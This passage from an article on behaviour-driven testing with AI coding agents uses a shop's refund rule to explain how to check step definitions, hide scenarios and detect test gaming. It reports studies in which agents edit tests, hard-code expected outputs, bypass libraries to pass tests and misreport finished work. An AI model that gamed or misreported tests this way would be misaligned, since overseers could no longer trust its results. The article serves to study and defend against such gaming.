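  function (ordered, delivered) {
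    this.order = shop.addOrder("lamp", delivered, delivered)
  })
```

One word has changed, and the software now has an order dated 10 March. It counts 26 days to 5 April and accepts the refund, so the scenario passes. The manager's text has not changed, and a real customer with the same lamp would still be refused a refund.

Choosing better dates wouldn't help. For a lamp delivered on 10 March, the faulty program would now accept a request on 9 April and refuse one on 10 April, as the shop wants. Every scenario with that Given line runs the same function, so the chance that the step definitions test the behaviour faithfully is zero for all of them. That chance is *g* in the formula for the chance of catching a misreading.

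### What a tester can look for

The step above never uses the `ordered` value it receives. That is a visible clue, because a value the manager put in the sentence should reach the software.

Other faults are in the Then step. This one looks like a check, but it returns the comparison instead of asserting it, so it can never fail:

```
Then("it is accepted", function () {
  return this.answer === "accepted"
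})
```

The next one can fail, but it works out the expected answer from the agent's own rule:

```
Then("it is accepted", function () {
  const days = daysBetween(this.order.ordered, this.day)
  const expected = days <= 30 ? "accepted" : "rejected"
  assert.equal(this.answer, expected)
})
```

For the lamp, `expected` is "rejected". The faulty software also returns "rejected", so the line "it is accepted" passes. A tester who finds arithmetic or a business rule in a step definition should ask why it is there, since the manager has already supplied the expected result.

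A When step can also bypass the real software, for instance by sending the request to a stand-in that always accepts. The tester has to trace the call to see whether it reaches the same code as a customer's request would. The throwaway demos in *Building to the Test* caused the same problem on a larger scale.

Even a real assertion run against real software can check the wrong thing. In *My Entire Test Suite Is AI-Written* (2026), a tester describes a program that printed the correct error message but reported success to the system that had started it. Every test that checked the message passed.

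### Does a step that runs test anything?

Two research teams have measured how well AI systems write step definitions, and they judged the results in completely different ways.

de Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon (2026), in *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development*, ran the generated steps. Their system, BrinAI, has one agent that plans, one that writes the step definitions and one that repairs them. A program checks that each line matches exactly one definition, then runs Cucumber. If the run fails because of the steps, the repairing agent receives the error log and instructions to make the smallest change that fixes the problem. BrinAI gets up to four attempts.

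The study tested BrinAI on 171 scenarios from open-source projects in Java, JavaScript or TypeScript, and Ruby. All the lines passed in 77 scenarios (45%), and some passed in another 42. The best baseline, a model given one prompt and one attempt, succeeded on 22. Some of BrinAI's advantage must come from its extra attempts, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the design. BrinAI cost about 10 cents per scenario and the baseline about half a cent.

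The 77 successes don't show that the steps would catch an error. The researchers had kept only scenarios that already passed with the developers' own step definitions, so a pass was always the right result. They included no faulty programs on which a scenario should fail. BrinAI's instructions called for using the real software, but empty functions would also have passed in Cucumber.

The repair loop is a bigger worry. Repairing the steps until the scenario passes makes sense when the software works, but if the software is wrong, the team needs to see the failure. An agent that can edit only the step definitions could then get a pass only by making the steps misreport whether the software does what the scenario describes.

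De Alcântara Júnior and colleagues recognise that passing doesn't show that a step tests the same behaviour as the original. They therefore also measured "reproduction recall", the share of method calls in the developers' step definitions that also appear in the generated ones:

```
recall = calls found in both / all calls in the developers' version
```

Recall averaged 0.39 over the 135 scenarios that produced a usable result, including some that didn't pass. JavaScript and TypeScript projects had the highest pass rate, 55%, but the lowest average recall, 0.24.

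Low recall doesn't prove that a step is wrong, because two programmers can check the same thing with different calls. One generated step looked up a link in much the same way as the developer's version and also guarded against missing data, yet it scored 0.5. High recall doesn't prove that a step is good either, because the measure compares the names of calls and ignores the values passed to them. The faulty refund step calls `addOrder`, as the sound one does, so it would score a perfect 1. In one of the study's examples, BrinAI's set-up code created a bid of 200 where the developer's had 100. That scenario didn't pass, but the different amount would not have affected recall.

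In *Bridging Behavior and Implementation*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) never ran the steps that their system, AutoGlue, generated. They argue that a run has no clear pass or fail result that could serve as a reliable oracle, that Given and When lines often have no visible outcome, and that the projects are hard to set up. The last point is fair. The BrinAI researchers got only 27 of 40 selected projects running, after configuring each by hand.

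Shi and colleagues instead compared 1,307 generated steps from eight Java projects with the developers' versions. They gave both versions of each step to a language model and used it to judge whether the generated one was usable.

| Verdict | AutoGlue | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it is | 603 (46%) | 289 (22%) |
| Needs a small fix | 457 (35%) | 517 (40%) |
| Not usable | 247 (19%) | 501 (38%) |

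People judged 120 of the steps themselves and broadly agreed with the model, though they found 28 unusable and it found only 20.

The verdicts are more informative than a pass rate because they identify what was wrong. In 18% of all the steps the main problem was a missing action, and in another 10% it was a wrong or imprecise value. Shi and colleagues describe these as small fixes. The edits are small, but the errors may not be, since the swapped date is also a one-word fix. Every generated step matched its sentence, so Cucumber wouldn't report any of the faulty steps as undefined.

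A scenario is right only if every step is right. Scenarios in the Java projects averaged eight lines. If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, eight steps would all be right only 66% of the time (0.95^8).

Both systems ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model well behind current ones, so newer agents would probably do better. But both studies also judged the steps using something the shop doesn't have. BrinAI worked with software that was known to pass, and Shi and colleagues had a developer's version of every step. A more useful experiment would put faults into working programs, keep the faults that the developers' steps catch, and count how many of them the generated steps also catch.

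### Making the scenario fail

A team can run a small version of that experiment itself. Rose's advice that a new scenario should fail before the feature exists is a start, but the reason for the failure matters. If the software has no refund function yet, the lamp scenario fails on the When line and Cucumber skips the Then line, so the team doesn't learn whether the Then line works.

For bug fixes, *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026) recommends running the same tests, with the same data, on the versions with and without the fix. The test for the bug must fail on the old version for the expected reason, because a timeout or a missing dependency can also make it fail. A short answer key records which claim should fail, at which assertion, and why. The precaution is warranted because two of the seven tests in *My Entire Test Suite Is AI-Written* used an identifier that the product rejects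 and stopped during set-up, before their real assertions ran.

For the lamp, the answer key might be "Then line: expected accepted, got rejected". A temporary refund function that refuses everyone should produce exactly that. The team could also seed a more specific fault by making the software count from the order date. This is what the lamp scenario would do in each case:

| Step definitions | Software refuses every refund | Software counts from the order date |
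|---|---|---|
| Sound | Fails | Fails |
| Comparison returned, not asserted | Passes | Passes |
| Expected answer recomputed from the order date | Passes | Passes |
| Stand-in that always accepts | Passes | Passes |
| Delivery date stored as the order date | Fails | Passes |

If the scenario passes on deliberately faulty software, it has a bad step. Software that refuses everyone exposes three of the four bad steps, but it misses the swapped date because it refuses the lamp whatever dates it receives. The more specific fault exposes all four, but somebody has to think of it, and the agent's code may already contain it unnoticed. To avoid these problems, the team can make two versions of the software, one for each starting date, and require the scenario to pass on one and fail on the other. A step with the swapped date fails this check because the scenario passes on both versions.

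Mutation testing automates the idea by making many small changes to a program, such as turning 30 into 31, and rerunning the tests after each one. freeCodeCamp's *How to Stop Letting AI Agents Fake Their Own Tests* presents a tool that turns Given-When-Then criteria into tests and uses mutation to show whether those tests check anything. skills.sh's *Robert C. Martin Acceptance Pipeline Best Practices* covers changing the example values in the scenarios instead of the program. For example, if the lamp's refund request moves from 5 April to 5 May, the scenario should fail.

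Changing the values can't expose the swapped date, because the faulty program and bad step together give the same answer as a correct program and step for every set of dates. It may be easier to check what the software received. If the test report printed the stored order under each Given line, the manager could see an order dated 10 March below a sentence with the date 1 March, without reading any JavaScript.

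### Reusing reviewed steps

A step definition needs careful review only once, unless someone changes it. The step definitions in Shi and colleagues' projects averaged seven lines and had little branching, so a tester could check one in a few minutes. The manager could then reuse the same Given line with different dates in as many scenarios as they liked.

An AI system can help find the right existing step. Paduraru, Zavelca and Stefanescu built one that matches new lines to existing code, described in *Agentic AI for Behavior-Driven Development Testing Using Large Language Models*. According to de Alcântara Júnior and colleagues, it chose correctly for 1,484 of 1,983 test variants, or about 75%. That is too low to trust without a person confirming the match, because even a sound step fails as a check if it is attached to the wrong sentence.

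Existing steps also help an agent write new ones. When AutoGlue had no access to similar steps from the same project, the number of usable steps it produced dropped from 603 to 502. An agent that copies from a project will presumably copy the project's mistakes too.

Reusing step definitions saves less work than expected in a large or changing project. The largest project in the AutoGlue study supplied 615 different step definitions, which would be over 4,000 lines at the average length. Across the eight projects, developers changed each definition four times on average, and every change needs another review. A new kind of case, such as an order in two boxes, also needs a new step.

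### Expected results in tables

Reviews that go out of date also prompted a proposal by Matteo Vaccari, a developer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. In early 2026 he interviewed 26 Thoughtworks developers at an organisation that had invested heavily in coding agents. *Tests as data* (Vaccari, 2026) reports that when he asked whether they trusted their tests, they invariably said not that much. They might review a test when the agent first wrote it, but the agent later changed both code and tests as it added features, so they no longer knew whether the tests protected the right behaviour.

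These developers all worked for one organisation, and Vaccari measured their trust but did not count how many tests had deteriorated. He also cites industry reports of rising defects and thinks worse tests may be one cause, but says he isn't certain.

He argues that when AI writes the code, developers become its customers, so the main contract between people and the AI should be customer tests, like those in Extreme Programming, instead of developer tests. He adds that this contract is easier to protect from unexpected changes if it consists of data instead of code. Custom test formats used to take a lot of work because someone had to write and maintain the program that read them, but AI has made that much easier.

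Vaccari showed how this works in a May talk, *A Harness for Behaviour*. The AI builds the runner, a program that feeds each row of a table to the software and compares the result with the expected one. The AI also drafts the table, which a person then checks and adds to. Vaccari favours this arrangement because people can understand a table that contains only what they care about, and can easily add rows. The table also doesn't depend on how the code works inside, and because the expected results are in a separate file, he can easily spot when the AI changes them.

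One example is an online shop that should reorder products when stock runs low. The AI's tests checked that one function had called another for each item in the basket, using stand-ins for parts of the program. Vaccari cared about whether the shop reordered the right amount, so he put that in a table of ten cases. Here are four of them:

| Case | Stock after the order | Safe level | Quantity reordered |
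|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the safe level | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One below the safe level | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| All stock sold | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More sold than in stock | −3 | 10 | 20 |

The rule above the table is to reorder enough to bring stock to twice the safe level. Taken literally, that means a shop with 9 items left needs 11 more, not the 20 listed, and five of the ten rows conflict with the rule in this way. Those rows would be right if the rule were to order twice the safe level. The example is only a slide, but it supports Vaccari's case for tables, since a reader can find the mismatch by subtraction. It also shows that a mistake can get past the person who checks the table.

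Vaccari traces the idea to Cunningham's Fit tables, the usual style of testing in Go, and specification by example, and he describes BDD as being about tests as communication. Gherkin already keeps the manager's expected results outside the code, and a Gherkin scenario can include a table of examples. The practical difference is that Gherkin needs a step definition for each kind of sentence, while a single runner can read every row of a refund table.

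That leaves less code to review, but the AI writes the runner too. If the runner reads the "delivered" column as the order date, every row has the same fault as the lamp scenario. Vaccari treats protecting the test harness and validating the tests as separate tasks.

Cucumber's FAQ advises against keeping test cases in Excel or CSV files, because people could no longer read the feature file as documentation of what the software does. This objection applies less to a plain-text table with its rule written above it, which the shop's manager could read as easily as a scenario. Some of Vaccari's other examples, though, are clearly for developers, such as one that lists web addresses, user roles and the error code 403.

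Tables work well for one rule with many variations, such as refund dates, but they suit some other behaviour less well. For a web page, Vaccari uses a list of actions and checks, which is closer to a scenario. He uses a small map made of letters to test whether woods block the line of sight in a board game.

### Locking the files

A team can stop the agent from editing the scenarios, the step definitions and the runner, or require a person to approve every change. This would have prevented the swap made in the refund step after a review. It doesn't correct a step that was already wrong when the team locked it, so the team has to run the checks with deliberately broken software first.

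Locking also stops some legitimate work. If the agent renames the refund function for a good reason, every refund scenario fails until somebody updates the step definition. With four changes per definition over a project's life, this could interrupt work regularly.

The agent also controls the functions that the steps call. If `addOrder` exists only for the tests, the agent can leave the locked step unchanged and swap the dates inside `addOrder`. The step should therefore create the order through the same code that handles a customer's purchase and delivery. If the tests need their own helper functions, the team has to review and lock those too.

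## Should the agent see the scenarios while it works?

Locking the scenario files stops the agent from changing them, but the agent can still read and run them as often as it likes. This is by design in BDD, where scenarios are meant to guide whoever builds the software. But an agent that can run the scenarios repeatedly can also keep adjusting its code until they pass, and code that passes doesn't always do what the stakeholders need.

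Suppose the agent reads the lamp scenario and sees that its refund code fails. It might start the 30 days at delivery, which is the right rule, or it might keep counting from the order date and raise the limit to 35 days. Either change makes the scenario pass. A scenario that the agent hasn't seen could catch the second change. For a kettle ordered on 1 March, delivered on 20 March and returned on 15 April, the shop gives a refund because only 26 days have passed since delivery, but the agent's code counts 45 days and refuses. If the manager had shown the agent both scenarios, it might have found the right rule sooner, but the shop would have had no unseen example left to check the code with.

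### Scenarios as a guide

Behat, a BDD tool for PHP, comes with guidance for teams that use coding agents. Under this guidance, people review the scenarios and step definitions, and the agent then changes the code until every scenario passes. Behat also provides a server through which agents can find and run the scenarios. A team can follow the guidance and still lock the files.

The best argument for showing the agent the scenarios is that they can keep it from misreading the requirements. Withheld scenarios can reveal a misreading only after the agent has written the code. By then it may have built other features on that code, and agents are bad at repairing their earlier mistakes.

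Old scenarios also help an agent. In one version of their experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the project, where the agent could read and run them, and hid only the tests for the current request. The two models with clean results in both versions, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, scored 4–5 percentage points higher than when all the tests were hidden. The agents could use the old tests to see when they had broken something. The old tests also revealed names and conventions that the hidden tests relied on, so some of the gain may come from the agents guessing the graders' preferences.

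Behat's guidance goes too far in treating the agreed behaviour as delivered once all the scenarios pass, because the refund code with the 35-day limit would pass them all.

### Scenarios outside the codebase

StrongDM, a company whose software manages access to other systems, took the opposite approach. Its three-person AI team started in July 2025 with the rule that people would neither write nor review the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) recalls that the agents soon took shortcuts to pass narrow tests. An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match the code.

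The team therefore turned to scenarios, its term for complete user stories, and often stores them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, which is a set of examples that researchers keep out of a model's training so they can later check whether it has learned a general pattern or only memorised what it was shown.

StrongDM's scenarios don't simply pass or fail. The team runs them many times and calculates what it calls satisfaction:

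```
satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs
```

A language model judges each run. This makes sense for software that contains AI, because a support assistant, for example, may word a correct answer differently every time. StrongDM also had agents build imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without affecting the real services.

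An average can hide a fault that occurs every time, though. If the shop ran 50 scenarios four times each, and the software refused the lamp refund on all four runs but did everything else well, satisfaction would be 196/200, or 98%. For a refund, which the shop either accepts or refuses, it is better to compare the software's answer with the manager's and require a match. The judge needs the manager's answer in any case, since a model given only the website's wording might rate the refusal satisfactory.

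There is some evidence that a model can judge whether software meets its acceptance criteria. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested a judge that reads code changes instead of user sessions. Changes that experts had accepted scored 98 out of 100 on average, unrelated changes scored 0, and code with the right names but no implementation never got full credit for a criterion. Those cases are easier to judge than the refund code, which is complete and relevant but gets one date wrong.

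In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) likens the withheld scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but very effective. He is less keen on StrongDM's suggestion to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. McCarthy gives no defect rates and no comparison with visible scenarios, so StrongDM's example shows that a company can work this way, but not how well the approach works.

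### A perfect score from an unused library

*Building to the Test* compares agents that could run the tests with agents that couldn't. Researchers at Microsoft asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table in a different web framework. The table lets users select and sort rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The agent had to deliver it as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own applications. The original table was the specification, so there was little room for misreading.

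The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser as a user would. A library has no screen of its own, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. Agents with access to the tests saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The study covered 18 runs, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5.

| What the agent had | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with part of the library missing or unused |
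|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Tests, and a warning not to treat them as the goal | 6 | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
| Tests without the warning | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

The run that scored 161 is an exception, but it is consistent with the pattern because the agent never ran the tests it had been given. Like the agents that had no tests, it built a genuine but incomplete library.

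In seven of the other 11 runs, the agent put at least one of four main functions directly into the demo page. The library either lacked that function or contained an unused second copy. One agent reported that it had implemented the table's parts, including sorting, selection and resizing, but it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

The researchers confirmed this by replacing a function in the library with an empty one and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the demo page couldn't have been using the library's version. The same change to a Claude library with the same perfect score made 12 of the 29 tests fail. None of the 12 unused copies in the study affected the results.

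Scenarios that run through the interface would miss this problem because they check only what happens on the screen. Suppose the shop wants one refund rule, shared by the website and the program used by staff who take phone calls. If the agent writes the rule into the web page instead, every refund scenario on the website passes even though the staff's program has no rule. The shop could catch this by running the same scenarios through the staff's program, or by disabling the shared rule and checking that the website's scenarios then fail. But the shop would have to think of doing this, and the manager may not know that a shared rule is supposed to exist.

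This doesn't make hiding the tests the better choice. The agents without them left out 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours. They wrote their own unit tests, but these didn't cover mouse or keyboard use. The best results in the study came from four Claude runs with access to the tests, where the agent passed all 222 and the demo used the library for all four functions.

Even these four runs were incomplete. Claude included its own tests and the file needed to publish the library in every run without the 222 tests, but in none of the runs with them. It seems to have dropped work that nobody was scoring. The problem appeared in two runs with the warning and five without it, so the warning may have helped, but the researchers changed other instructions at the same time. The study shows that the problem can happen, but one task and 18 runs are too few to show how common it is.

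### Single features and combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives agents some tests and hides others. Its 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests mostly try features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A hidden test would do all three in one query. The written specification requires the combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

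The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

```
gap = share of visible tests passed - share of hidden tests passed
```

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, but stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller. The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs had large gaps and some large ones did not. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are several releases old, and current ones would probably have smaller gaps on the same tasks.

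Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that an agent scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. The term clearly fits one program, written by an agent asked to build a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run. The program instead stored the right outputs for the visible test programs, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

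But the researchers found few such deliberate exploits when they inspected the generated programs. Agents much more often built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features didn't share information about the tables. The agent may have tried to build a proper database and failed.

Some gap would appear even if an agent ignored the visible tests, because combinations of features are harder. If three features each work 90% of the time and fail independently, a test that needs all three will pass only 73% of the time (0.9^3), a gap of 17 points without any gaming. To separate gaming from this added difficulty, SpecBench would have needed agents that worked from the specification alone, a comparison that *Building to the Test* included. If such agents had done just as badly on SpecBench's hidden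 tests, aiming at the visible ones couldn't explain the gap.

The hidden tests also cover more than combinations. Of the compiler's 299 hidden tests, 61 check that it rejects invalid programs. Another compiler, not built for SpecBench, which Claude wrote under constant human supervision, passed 98% of the visible tests and 83% of the hidden ones. It failed mainly because it accepted invalid programs, and the suite used to develop it had contained only valid ones. A set of refund scenarios would have the same gap if it included no case where the shop refuses a refund.

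A team that trusts the visible tests is misled whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different remedy. Hiding scenarios helps against an agent that writes code just to pass them. It does nothing for an agent that can't make vouchers and refunds work together, which might do better if it could see a scenario that uses both. Zhao and colleagues tried adding combinations of features to the visible tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks.

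### When the test contradicts the request

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made gaming easier to recognise by making the tests contradict the written request. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and either changed one expected result or added a test that conflicts with another. They told agents to follow the request and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that follows these instructions cannot pass, so any pass counts as cheating.

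GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed result. The published rates may be somewhat low because some of the altered test files were broken, and a file that doesn't run is hard to pass even by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 project tasks in one version and 66 in the other for this reason.

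The researchers then varied what agents could do with the tests:

| Access to the tests | Passes on impossible tasks | Work on the original, possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | Good |
| Read only | Fewer, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Good |
| None | Almost none | Worse |

Read-only access to the tests is equivalent to a locked scenario file. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had usually cheated by editing tests, but agents could still cheat in the code itself. The near-zero cheating rate with hidden tests is largely a result of the experiment's design, because an agent has no reason to produce a wrong answer if it doesn't know the tests require it. Hiding the tests also made agents do worse on the possible tasks, because they no longer had the tests to guide them.

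Letting agents submit several times and learn which tests had failed similarly raised both their average success on possible tasks, from 80% to 83%, and their cheating on impossible ones, from 33% to 38%. An option to stop and ask for a person worked much better, cutting GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting project tasks from 54% to 9%, though it changed Claude Opus 4.1's behaviour far less.

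At the shop, the request and the scenario can also disagree, but there the scenario is right. An agent that follows the website's outdated 12-month limit on vouchers fails the manager's scenario. If it adds an exception for 14-month-old vouchers, it passes but still refuses a 20-month-old one. The agent should ask the manager instead. A team that shows an agent its scenarios should therefore give it a way to report conflicts and make clear that doing so is an acceptable result.

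Newer models vary a great deal in how often they cheat. On the puzzle tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) instead measured the share of apparent passes that broke the rules on tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The share was 73% for Fable 5 but 11% for Fable 5.1, and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol but zero for GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. A team therefore can't assume that its next model will cheat as much, or as little, as its last one.

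Most tasks can be done, and agents seem to behave better when they can succeed. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents worked through 504 steps of more ordinary development. They edited test files in 445 of those steps because the tasks required new tests. They never marked a test to be skipped, and an agent's version of the tests never passed while the project's original tests failed.

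### Showing some scenarios and withholding others

The shop could show the agent at least one example of each rule and withhold others that apply the same rule to different facts. For example, it could show the lamp scenario and withhold the kettle scenario. An agent that has implemented the delivery rule would pass both, but one that has only raised the limit to 35 days would fail the kettle scenario.

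Withholding a rule makes less sense when it appears nowhere else. If the manager already knows that the website is wrong about vouchers, they should tell the agent before it builds the feature. Withheld scenarios are more useful for rules that the manager thinks are clear. A failure there can show that the request was ambiguous and that the manager should recheck similar requests.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives an idea of how many failures withheld tests can catch. The researchers showed models some tests of a program's function and security and kept others back. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed the hidden ones. One program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but failed on addresses with many subdomains and other unusual forms.

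Giving the model feedback from the visible tests couldn't solve this. In one set of 55 programs, five failed the hidden tests, but all 55 passed the visible ones. The model therefore had no failures to correct and revised nothing, and more rounds of feedback wouldn't have changed that.

### How much to reveal after a failure

When a withheld scenario fails, the shop has to decide what to tell the agent. It could report only that something is wrong, or it could give the number of failures, the names of the failed scenarios, or one complete counterexample. For the kettle, a counterexample would include the three dates and the answer the shop wanted.

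Even a rejection with no explanation helped the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, though it also led them to break things that had worked. A counterexample gives the agent much more information, so it doesn't have to guess which feature is at fault and can compare the two dates with its own calculation.

At the other extreme, the agents in *Building to the Test* could get the name and result of every test at any time, and one of them ran the tests 114 times. They never saw the tests' code, but the names and results were enough to make the tests a target. The researchers suggest trying tighter limits, such as capping the number of runs, giving a count of failures without names, or giving a verdict only at the end. They haven't tested these, so nobody knows yet how much an agent can learn about the tests before it starts building to them.

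Showing the agent a counterexample also means that scenario is no longer an independent check. Once the agent has the kettle's dates and answer, it can make that one case pass, so a later pass is no better evidence than a pass on the lamp. The shop should keep the kettle scenario, because it can still reveal a later change that breaks the rule, but should count it as a visible scenario from then on. The manager needs a new example to check the repair. Writing one takes little effort if the step definitions already work, since the manager only has to choose another product, new dates and the right answer.

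### How a withheld set wears out

A set of scenarios can wear out even if the agent never reads one. Suppose an agent keeps producing faulty versions of a feature, and each has a 10% chance of passing the withheld set because the scenarios happen to miss its fault. The shop sends back every version that fails and accepts the first one that passes. If the chances are independent, this is how likely it is to accept a faulty version:

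```
after 1 attempt:    10%
after 5 attempts:   1 - 0.9^5  = 41%
after 20 attempts:  1 - 0.9^20 = 88%
```

This can happen even if the agent doesn't cheat or remember anything, because the shop keeps trying until a version passes, and some versions pass by luck. The figures are only illustrative, and a good agent would often fix the fault before its twentieth attempt. But a pass on the twentieth run is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

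Feedback helps the agent fit its code to hidden scenarios faster, because it no longer has to rely on luck. If it learns which scenarios failed, it can change the relevant code and see whether the result changes. When there are only two possible answers, one failure reveals the right one. Starting a new conversation doesn't make the scenarios independent again, because the code still reflects what the agent learned in earlier sessions. People can also leak the answers, for example when a developer reads a failed scenario and adds a hint to the next request.

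In an earlier experiment included in Zhao and colleagues' paper, the score that agents could see became a worse guide to realistic performance over many rounds. The agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. They could see how fast each program ran alone, but not whether it made training a complete AI model any faster. After 10 rounds, the share of programs that had improved on the visible measure was 26 percentage points higher than the share that had improved in realistic use. After 100 rounds, the difference was 58 points. Those agents saw an exact score every time, so a set of scenarios that returns only a verdict should remain a useful check for longer.

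StrongDM's scenarios may have this problem too. In machine learning, a holdout set gives a fair result because researchers use it rarely, ideally once. According to Willison, StrongDM's agents constantly ran the scenarios against the systems as they were being built. If the results guided the next version, the scenarios gradually became part of the development process, even though their text was stored elsewhere. McCarthy doesn't report how often the team replaces them.

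The shop can measure how much the old scenarios have weakened as a check by asking the manager for a few new ones about the same rules, without showing anyone the old results. If the software passes 49 of 50 old scenarios but only 14 of 20 new ones, the old set has probably stopped being a useful check. The comparison means little unless the new scenarios are about as difficult as the old ones. It also helps to hold back a few scenarios and run them once, just before release. If one fails, the shop can give it to the agent as a counterexample, but then needs new scenarios to check the repair.

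## What is lost when the same model writes the scenarios and the code?

Withheld scenarios wear out, so the shop keeps needing new ones. The cheapest author is a model, and the most convenient model is the agent that is already building the refund feature. If that agent counts the 30 days from the order, it might write this:

```
Scenario: Refund after the return period
  Given an order placed on 1 March
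  When the customer asks for a refund on 5 April
  Then it is refused
```

This scenario could easily be mistaken for the manager's work because it covers one rule, uses actual dates and ends with an observable outcome. It passes because the agent's code refuses the refund, but it documents a policy the shop never had.

The plain wording does help, because a manager who can't read the agent's unit test can read this scenario and object to it. But an agent that counts from the order date doesn't need the delivery date, so the scenario leaves it out, as the draft about a lamp ordered 35 days ago did, and the manager may still approve it.

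The scenario can also do harm later. Suppose its step definition sets delivery nine days after the order date for every test order. If another agent corrects the refund rule, the scenario will fail, and an agent told to keep every scenario passing may put the error back.

### Four arrangements

A team can separate the writing of scenarios from the building to different degrees. These four arrangements go from the least separation to the most:

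| Who writes the scenarios? | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The building session, after the code | Nothing | The session's misreading, and expected outcomes copied from the code |
| The building session, before the code | Copying from the code | The session's misreading, which now passes from the scenarios into the code |
| A fresh context of the same model | The builder's conversation, plan and code | The model's tendency to read the same words in the same way |
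| Another provider's model | Habits peculiar to one model | Errors that many models make |

No arrangement supplies a fact that is missing from the request. All four authors would read the same website, which doesn't say when the 30 days begin. Another model might expose the problem by luck, if it guessed that they begin on delivery and its scenario then failed on the agent's code.

### Writing the scenarios first

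A language model continues from whatever is already in its input, so faulty code in a conversation can influence the tests that follow. To measure this, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models each write ten programs for every task in three sets of Python problems. For each task, they kept at most one program that ran but gave wrong answers, choosing the one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests.

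The models' tests caught about 14% of the faults when written after faulty code, compared with 25% when written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step appeared to make no difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also gives an example in which tests generated from buggy code expect the buggy behaviour. It cites earlier work in which such tests exposed far fewer bugs than tests generated from correct code.

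Writing tests first nearly doubled the detection rate, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so the detection rate would probably be higher for ordinary ones. Some faults were missed because the tests were weak, and others because the tests expected the wrong behavior.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wrong expected results. Corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written Python functions, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. Since the right inputs were already supplied, wrong expected results may explain many of the missed faults.

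Writing scenarios first creates another problem in an ordinary session, because the agent then writes code to make them pass. BDD intends this for scenarios that come from the manager, but when the agent writes the refund scenario itself, that scenario leads directly to code that counts from the order date.

### Starting again with a fresh context

Writing the scenarios in a fresh context prevents the model from copying the builder's plan or code. But the same model is still reading the request, so a phrase that misled it once may mislead it again.

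An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model handles 100 requests. It misreads 95 clear ones 1% of the time and five confusing ones 80% of the time. For simplicity, each request has only one possible misreading, and each new session reads it independently:

```
misread by the builder:  95 × 0.01  + 5 × 0.8  = 4.95
misread by both:         95 × 0.01² + 5 × 0.8² = 3.21
share repeated:          3.21 / 4.95           = 65%
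```

The model misreads only about 5% of all requests, but a fresh context repeats 65% of the builder's misreadings because nearly all of them come from the confusing requests. This 65% is the *c* in the formula for the chance of catching a misreading.

### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April tested whether a fresh context finds more faults than the builder's own tests, and whether another provider's model finds even more. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before running it.

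The researchers used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the first, which stores documents and takes payments. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the second, for booking rooms, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the third, for equipment loans. The author of each service also deliberately added faults to it, 14, 17 and 15 respectively, for a total of 46. Each fault was a small change to a correct program, and the changed program still passed a few visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

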